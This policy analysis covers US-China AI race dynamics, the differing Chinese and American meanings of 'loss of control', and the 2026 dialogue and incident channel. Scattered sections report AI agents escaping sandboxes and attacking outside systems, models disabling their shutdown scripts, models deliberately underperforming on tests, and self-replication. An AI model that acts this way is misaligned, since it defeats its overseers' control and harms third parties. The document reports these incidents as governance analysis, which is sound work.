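Playing the game repeatedly could help. Suppose that the states play it every year at *D* = 100, and each is careful until the other rushes, after which both rush every year. A state that rushes first gains 1 that year and loses 7 in every later year, so a government doesn't gain overall by rushing if it gives each year at least an eighth of the weight it gives the year before. But this works only if each side can see what the other is doing and a year's lead isn't decisive. People who favour a race often think such a lead would be decisive.

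### The case for restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival would therefore have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the project would be very difficult to hide because of the data centres and energy it would need. The rival might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

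The same assumption implies a greater risk from loss of control. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would also be harder to control. A state could probably gain such an advantage only through a very rapid jump in the system's ability, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over everyone else in their country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

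They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which a state would break an agreement only if it thought the other was likely to break it. Checks on compliance could therefore be far from perfect. However, their payoff table, read in the usual order, makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does. It fits their description only if the two numbers are swapped in each cell where one side cooperates and the other does not.

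Their own example shows how this can fail. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. It therefore goes ahead, preferring a 10% chance of disaster to 20%. The comparison is different for everyone else. If China were also 10% likely to lose control, American restraint would reduce the chance of a loss of control from 10% to 2%. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could remove the 20% risk that leads the United States to go ahead.

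Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They say an AI arms race carries the familiar risks of being overtaken and provoking a war, plus a third risk that AI itself ends up in control. They doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun, and fear that American talk of one could start it. They also have less faith in a ban, because better methods will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research.

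Two formal models lead to different conclusions about whether the severity of the danger affects states' choices. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose to race or pause, and self-interest can favour a moratorium, depending on the gap between their abilities, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and uncertainty about the technology. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state that waits does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so the severity of the catastrophe does not change the point at which deploying the technology benefits the state. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes.

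The simple game gives the same result if the chance of escape is 8% regardless of what anyone does. The risk of escape then lowers every payoff by 0.08*D*, and rushing is always better by 5. The disagreement is therefore about whether one state's care makes much difference to the chance of escape. Care can clearly make a difference to escapes from a laboratory, since OpenAI's commercial safeguards made its models far less likely to attack outside systems. The pessimistic model fits better if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody could control and that one country or the other is sure to build.

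### Bessent's objection to a pause

"We can't pause," Bessent said at an event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. The newspaper thought the remarks were aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, so they may have been campaign messaging more than negotiating policy. But the view is widespread. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes both American parties as convinced that the country must not lose the race or let regulation hold it back.

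At *D* = 100, the United States would rush whether or not China paused. Bessent's reasoning fits *D* = 150 much better, where rushing is the right response only if the rival also rushes. If he meant "because" literally, a credible Chinese commitment would remove his objection. The Center for American Progress also sees this possibility, but warns that the American position might not change.

Bessent's fear of falling behind also changes the game. At *D* = 200, care was the better choice whatever the rival did, because falling behind was worth 0. If a government considers falling behind worse than −1, the game becomes a trust dilemma again, because falling behind a rushing rival is then worse than joining the rush. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind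 a rival. A government can therefore fully accept safety researchers' warnings about the danger and still refuse to stop first.

Bessent's assumption that he knows what China would do is less well supported. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. But the evidence is mixed. Xi told officials as early as 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and Xiao reports that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai now talk publicly about artificial general intelligence, while stressing safety. China is certainly competing hard in AI, but whether it would refuse a mutual slowdown is unknown, because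 nobody has reported a serious American offer of one.

Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have advanced AI. That is a reasonable concern about systems that obey their owners, but it has little bearing on escape, because neither side would control an escaped system.

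He objects to a pause, but a government can reduce the risk of escape without one, for example by requiring stronger sandboxes. Eight days after the remark, he said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo's Axios report *Scoop* (2026). Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish a general technological lead, which they think the United States can pursue, from a race to superintelligence.

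### Chinese suspicion of safety talks

Many people in China suspect that American concern about safety is partly a way of holding China back. Xiao describes Washington as eager to discuss frontier AI's risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. After Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

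American officials have given these suspicions some basis. Bessent calls it very important to keep advanced chips from other countries, and the Trump administration openly seeks dominance in AI. A limit on everyone's development would also tend to preserve American companies' slight lead.

To include this in the game, suppose that being careful together freezes an American lead, so that it is worth 7 to the United States and only 3 to China, with everything else unchanged at *D* = 150. China now gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if both are careful and 2.5 if it rushes alone, so it does better by rushing whatever the United States does. The United States expects this and rushes too. China can therefore fear an escape as much as the United States does and still reject the agreement. It might accept one that gave it something in return, such as easier access to chips, but many in Washington would see that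 as rewarding China for catching up.

In late August, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for talks on AI. The talks should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done much to meet the second principle, because Washington had restricted the release of some Anthropic and OpenAI models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones, and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. That is a fair answer to the charge of double standards, but it would probably not reassure the Chinese government, whose main complaint is about chips.

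American agencies, for their part, accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and think the Chinese government may have known. When China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao worries that such reciprocal actions will escalate and undermine the talks, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.

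### What rivals can safely share

If each government is safer when the other's laboratories are careful, each has some reason to help the other become more careful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far governments could do this without harming themselves. It considers the dangers that joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. It then compares four areas of research.

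| Area | Example | Main worry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems and computers | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or one side might plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols and good practice | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for protecting model weights | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies | Lower |
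| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | Someone could use the same computers to build more dangerous systems | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Methods for bringing out a model's best performance can also improve it | Higher |

Bucknall and colleagues stress that the harder areas are still worth considering. Sharing tests for biased answers, for example, reveals much less than sharing tests for hacking, and governments can share general testing software without revealing what they test. They also suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw, so that neither side could easily hide one.

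The most useful protocols for preventing escape are probably those that protect weights. Two governments can agree on what a secure system must do without revealing how their own companies do it, as countries already do with encryption standards. Better protection would also make weights harder to steal, so each side has a selfish reason to adopt the standard at home. But protection against theft gives neither side a selfish reason to help its rival, because its own spies would then find it harder to steal the rival's weights.

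Verifying a rival's precautions against escape is harder than agreeing on what those precautions should be. Katzke and Futerman explain that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They expect this problem to be manageable for a superintelligence project, which would need huge and visible data centres, but not for AI in general, whose military and civilian uses look almost the same. Preventing escape seems closer to the second case, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the agents inside have a route to the internet.

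Each side's incentive to cheat on an agreement also depends on how quickly its rival would notice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values a working agreement at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose that winning the race is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the rival notices quickly, the cheater has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than keeping the agreement. If late discovery raises the chance of winning to 80%, cheating is worth 1.44, more than keeping the agreement.

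A state can also reassure an adversary without inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests sharing results redacted to avoid conceding any advantage. The adversary would still have to trust that the redactions hid nothing important.

The main objection to sharing safety research is that it also helps a competitor build better products. Bucknall and colleagues give two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can improve both safety and performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do and also makes it better at many tasks. A company whose agents are easier to control can also sell them to more cautious customers.

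The Center for American Progress replies that alignment and control methods give no lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret makes it more likely that somebody else will lose control of a system. It favours publishing some American safety research even if China publishes nothing, partly because Chinese companies might build that research into open-weight models used worldwide. Rendall and colleagues also favour sharing alignment solutions, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing seems right for methods that mainly keep a system under control, but laboratories will often disagree about which methods those are.

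Safety knowledge could also encourage governments to take more risks. In the earlier game with *D* = 150, both states are careful and the chance of escape is 1%. If they share a technique that halves the chance of escape in every case, it falls to 0.5% when both are careful, 2.5% when one rushes and 4% when both rush. Each state then does better by rushing, whatever its rival does (a payoff of 6.25 rather than 4.25 if the rival is careful, and −1 rather than −3.75 if it rushes). If both respond by rushing, the chance of escape rises to 4%, four times what it was before they had the technique. If they had been rushing from the start, the technique would have cut the risk from 8% to 4%. Sharing therefore looks best where the race is already under way, or where the technique helps only developers who take the time to use it properly.

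Some of the most useful knowledge is already public. OpenAI and Hugging Face have published long accounts of the July attack, including the warning signs OpenAI's staff missed, and Alibaba's researchers disclosed what Rome had done. A laboratory in either country can check its own systems for the same signs without waiting for a government agreement.

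## How the United States, China and other powers describe the danger

Governments that promise to prevent "loss of control" may have different events in mind. By September 2024, China's government had published an explicit description of an AI system escaping human control, and it has since repeated and expanded that description. But Chinese texts also use "loss of control" for several other problems. The Trump administration has mostly talked about keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and addressed rogue agents in detail only after the incidents of summer 2026.

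### China's safety frameworks

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, has overseen three AI safety frameworks, one each September since 2024. The first framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second added that this might follow a sudden leap in the system's intelligence, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, a syndicated Reuters report.

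Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the second edition, Framework 2.0, puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. Under the framework, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and its computer emergency centre published the framework after consulting universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

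Framework 2.0 is guidance, not law, but Sheehan and Singer don't think it is mostly for show, because its main audience seems to have been Chinese. The CAC launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first framework had also quickly led to technical standards. These are good reasons to take the text seriously, but they don't show how much weight China gives to loss of control. It is one of nearly 30 risks in the framework, and China's binding AI rules up to then had mainly concerned politically sensitive content.

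TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as already present. Its preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, with models improving themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. A box on unexpected behaviour gives three examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and attacked real outside systems. This last example closely matches the Hugging Face attack, although the committee names no company.

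TC260 also describes agents that start with a legitimate task and, with no human attacker involved, form their own intention to attack. In severe cases, they could cause a widespread incident without warning. In the same document, however, the committee calls innovation the first priority. It also lists the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software as a risk inherent in AI.

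### Xi's speech and the rules for agents

President Xi Jinping raised the subject's standing on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and later for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control". Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems only the day before, so the speech was probably not a response to it.

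In the sentence after his call for human control, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials commonly use about American export controls. His first recommendation was to encourage open source. This is in tension with the call for control, since TC260 itself acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

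In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the "stop button". Both quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its list leaves out the less encouraging ones.

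CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 14 September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to American AI executives' calls for a slowdown by warning against "fearmongering". It also reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* called the executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. A day later, PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quoted Guo as saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". Guo's two statements are compatible if Chinese officials consider the danger real but think that standards and state oversight can manage it, which is how CNA describes their general view.

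Chinese officials have begun to write rules for AI agents, the clearest sign that they expect trouble from them. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get past sandboxes and attack real systems.

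Chinese companies have had less public experience of such behaviour. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". But The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), which reports his remark, also mentions that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a security test. (The newspaper attributes the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security. NDTV describes the sandbox as the UK AI Security Institute's.)

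### The meanings of "loss of control" in Chinese

The usual Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car or a spreading fire. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition of it for AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything short of control, as they define it, counts as a loss. According to the Center for American Progress, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out how many definitions are in use. Recent Chinese texts contain at least four.

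| What is out of control | Where the usage appears | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system that gains resources, copies itself and competes with people | CAC frameworks of 2024 and 2025 | Full escape |
| An agent that exceeds its permissions or its task | Agent guidelines of May 2026; Framework 3.0 | Control incident |
| Knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Framework 2.0 | Misuse or proliferation |
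| The worldwide development of AI | *Global Times* editorial, September 2026 | Runaway progress, or a failure of governance |

Foreign readers could easily misunderstand what Framework 2.0 means by "loss of control" when it discusses weapons. Sheehan and Singer quote it as describing the danger of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" that would help terrorists build weapons. The AI system might obey its user perfectly while explaining how to make a nerve agent, which is misuse rather than loss of control by most Western definitions.

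When "loss of control" refers to AI's development, the phrase can become a criticism of the United States. *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese state newspaper, argued that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of loss of control in the technology's development everywhere, CNA reports. On that view, China's participation keeps AI under control, and American restrictions are part of the danger.

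Experts who advise on policy also differ in what they mean by "loss of control". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, summarises several essays from May 2026. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote about losing control of AI agents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote about loss of control in "autonomous systems". Both are fairly close to American usage. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, used the phrase much more broadly, to cover a loss of control over AI that could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises.

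Two related terms are also ambiguous. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to guess whether a Chinese official is worried about an accident or an attack. "Secure and controllable", which appears in Xi's speech, was already common in Chinese technology policy about ten years earlier, when it largely described equipment that a foreign company or government could not secretly tamper with or cut off. An official who wants AI to be controllable may therefore be thinking of reliance on American chips as well as the behavior of China's own AI agents.

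Sheehan and Singer think one of the Communist Party's fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". This is their interpretation, but it fits the rules on political content. The CAC would regard a chatbot that criticised the Party at a user's request as a failure of control, even though the chatbot was following instructions.

All this makes it hard to separate "genuine security threats" from technological competition, as the CCTV post of late August demanded. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that the account behind the post often signals official thinking, and that the post called for all participants to draw the line jointly. Cai similarly wrote in May that China would not accept being fitted into risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An escaping agent should count as a security threat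 wherever the line is drawn, but whether weapons knowledge, open-weight models and chip exports do would be open to argument.

### The American focus on who has the models

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. He raised the issue again at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in late August. The Center for American Progress suggests that this could be an indirect way to address loss of control. That reading seems generous, because Bessent's concern is who possesses a model, and a rule about possession would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face.

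Trump's main executive order on the subject, of 2 June 2026, has a similar emphasis. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Under the policy statement, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government is to harden computer systems against external threats, protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and develop the country's advanced AI capabilities. None of these aims concerns a model that acts against its own developer.

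A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) comes closer to describing loss of control. It mentions models that can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input", but such a model could still be attacking a target that a person chose. The order dates from more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when few officials had reason to think about agents choosing their own targets.

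Under the order, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licences. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while NIST, whose specialists already test models for several companies, has only a consultative role. The order does not directly mention testing, or specify what officials should do with the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered.

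The framework the agencies then drew up might answer this, but the government had not published it by September, and campaigners had gone to court to obtain it. The Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system despite the order's wording, because the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't tell whether officials check only what a model could do for a hacker, or also whether it tends to break out of sandboxes and hide what it is doing, which matters at least as much for rogue AI.

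President Biden's executive order of October 2023 named three dangers that made an AI model subject to special reporting, including an ability to evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling AI systems, but mainly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence.

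The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have changed this. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, which defines a "control incident", covers the kind of agent that the June order did not cover. But it is only advice, and developers can disregard it.

Some U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including some losses of control, and that New York requires notification within about 72 hours. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified on that ground.

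American official language has also become harder to translate. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that Trump ordered the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese official reading an American government paper on the risks of super intelligence must now work out whether it means superintelligence in the researchers' sense or ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

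### Europe, Britain, Russia and India

The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to guard against loss of control. Its AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the dangers it mentions include models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based, must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, which refused, must still comply with the Act in some other way.

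The EU's texts treat loss of control and help with weapons as separate categories, while China's Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" for both. The EU's definition also covers unreliable control, so European regulators could in principle ask about an agent's behaviour long before it attacked anyone. This is difficult because most of the companies they need to question are American or Chinese.

Britain relies more on testing than on law. It set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying the institute would concentrate on crime and national security. The institute has continued to work on loss of control since then, publishing its tests of self-replication and reporting unauthorised attacks by its own AI agents. It depends largely on developers' willingness to give it access.

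Britain also obtained the broadest early agreement on wording, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. In it, the United States, China, India, the EU and others recognised risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Almost any government could accept a phrase this vague, but the declaration separates misuse from loss of control, a distinction that later Chinese and American texts often fail to make.

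Russia was not among the signatories. Its clearest official statement on the danger is probably the national code of AI ethics that companies and government bodies launched in 2021. The code's clause on recursively self-improving AI calls for developers to cooperate in preventing threats from general-purpose "strong" AI and for the state to control its use. The code is voluntary and old for this field, and it gives little idea of what Moscow would do about an escaped agent in 2026.

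India's government listed loss of control among the risks in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, alongside malicious use, bias and threats to national security. It decided against a new general law on AI for now. GCSP describes India and many poorer countries as more concerned with who gets access to frontier models, and on what terms.

### The first report of the UN scientific panel

That concern also appeared at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the dialogue, the American delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth, and the EU delegate warned of a race to the bottom.

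The meeting received the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This may help governments that disagree about policy to accept the findings, but each can still decide for itself what to do about them.

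### What scientists from both countries have said together

Scientists have been more specific than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings that began in England in October 2023, bring together prominent Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines". One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The other four concern systems that seek undue power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their developers about whether they can do any of these things.

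The line on copying limits what a system is able to do, even if it has never tried. Palisade's tests suggest that a freely downloadable Chinese model had crossed this line by 2026, at least on machines with planted weaknesses. The scientists could not enforce their lines, and neither government has adopted all five.

At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, they warned that loss of human control over AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

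The people who attend such meetings are probably unusually worried, so their agreement could be misleading. Wasil and Durgin tried to cover a wider group in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which compares public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the two countries. They found experts in both who feared artificial general intelligence, a rapid "intelligence explosion" and systems that escape human control, so these fears are not peculiar to Americans. The study can't show how common the fears are in either country, because it relies on statements that people chose to make in public. It also predates the incidents of 2026.

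Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them, CNA reports. Some of the Chinese scientists have access to officials. Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng help lead China's AI safety institute, and all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, according to MIRI.

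Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In that collection, Sun lists loss of control over advanced AI as a technical risk and its use by terrorists as a risk of application, whereas Framework 2.0 combines the two.

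### Shared words and different fears

GCSP finds four dangers that recur in the major powers' texts: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't predict or control. A government can imagine a human enemy behind the first three. GCSP calls the fourth the most debated and the hardest to define.

By the autumn of 2026, however, Chinese and American officials were describing at least one kind of rogue behaviour in nearly the same terms. Wang Lihong described a frontier model that gets past its sandbox and attacks real systems. That is a control incident under the American guidance, and it would fall under the EU's code as well. China and the United States could probably agree on how to describe such an event more easily than on a definition of "loss of control".

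The major powers agree less about the danger from AI systems that do what their users want. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, NDTV reports. He was writing about powerful American tools, which would worry him even if they always obeyed their users. American officials have a similar worry about criminals using Chinese open-weight models, while Xi recommends open source to the world.

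The United States and China are furthest apart over chips. If Washington stopped selling chips to a Chinese laboratory for fear that the laboratory would lose control of its agents, American officials could call this a safety measure, but in TC260's framework, cutting off the chips is itself one of the risks.

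## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what has been proposed

The United States and China announced their first agreement on AI incidents in September 2026. It sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, schedules the next session for November, and provides for a channel through which each government can tell the other about incidents. American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks that led to it. Each government published its own three-sentence version of the agreement. Many other claims about what the two have agreed come from only one side.

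| Meeting | What both governments have confirmed | What only one has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI's risks | China: it objected to American restrictions. US: it raised Chinese misuse of AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of note |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments would hold talks on AI | US: the talks would lead to a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
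| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, another session in November, and an incident channel | US: both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | China: Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. US: people must take part in major military decisions |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which each side explained its view of the risks. No second round followed, and the arrangement lapsed when the Biden administration left office.

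Analysts disagree about what went wrong. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Americans were generalists too. The attendance list doesn't fit either account very well. China sent people from its science ministry and its AI regulator, the CAC, and the United States sent people from the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. But a list of ministries doesn't show how much their representatives knew or what they could decide.

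In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement and that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's. The statement concerns what governments choose to delegate to AI, so it has little to do with AI systems escaping human control.

Bessent announced the next attempt at an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in a television interview on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it five days later, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no formal statement. Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after 18 weeks.

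On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent also wanted a common understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that nobody can control, according to the South Korean news report *베선트, 중국에 'AI 사고 대비 연락망·AI 위험 공동 대응' 제안* (Lee). His list went beyond his earlier focus on terrorists and criminals.

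The agreement followed within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two slightly different versions. The American text promises the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November, and the Chinese text uses the term AI throughout. China's Ministry of Commerce describes the dialogue as part of the trade consultations that He and Bessent lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks too.

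Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The leaders may well have agreed on the principle, since it resembles the Lima statement, but so far only one official has described it in any detail.

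It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gives the date as 27 November, but nobody has confirmed that officials met that day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) treats the promised exchange as the leaders' own meeting. If so, the exchange took place on 19 November, but the presidents are unlikely to have settled how the incident channel would work.

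### What an incident channel would need

A working channel needs an agreed trigger, a standard message, a recipient, and some expectation of what happens next. None of this is public, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The most detailed proposal, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response.

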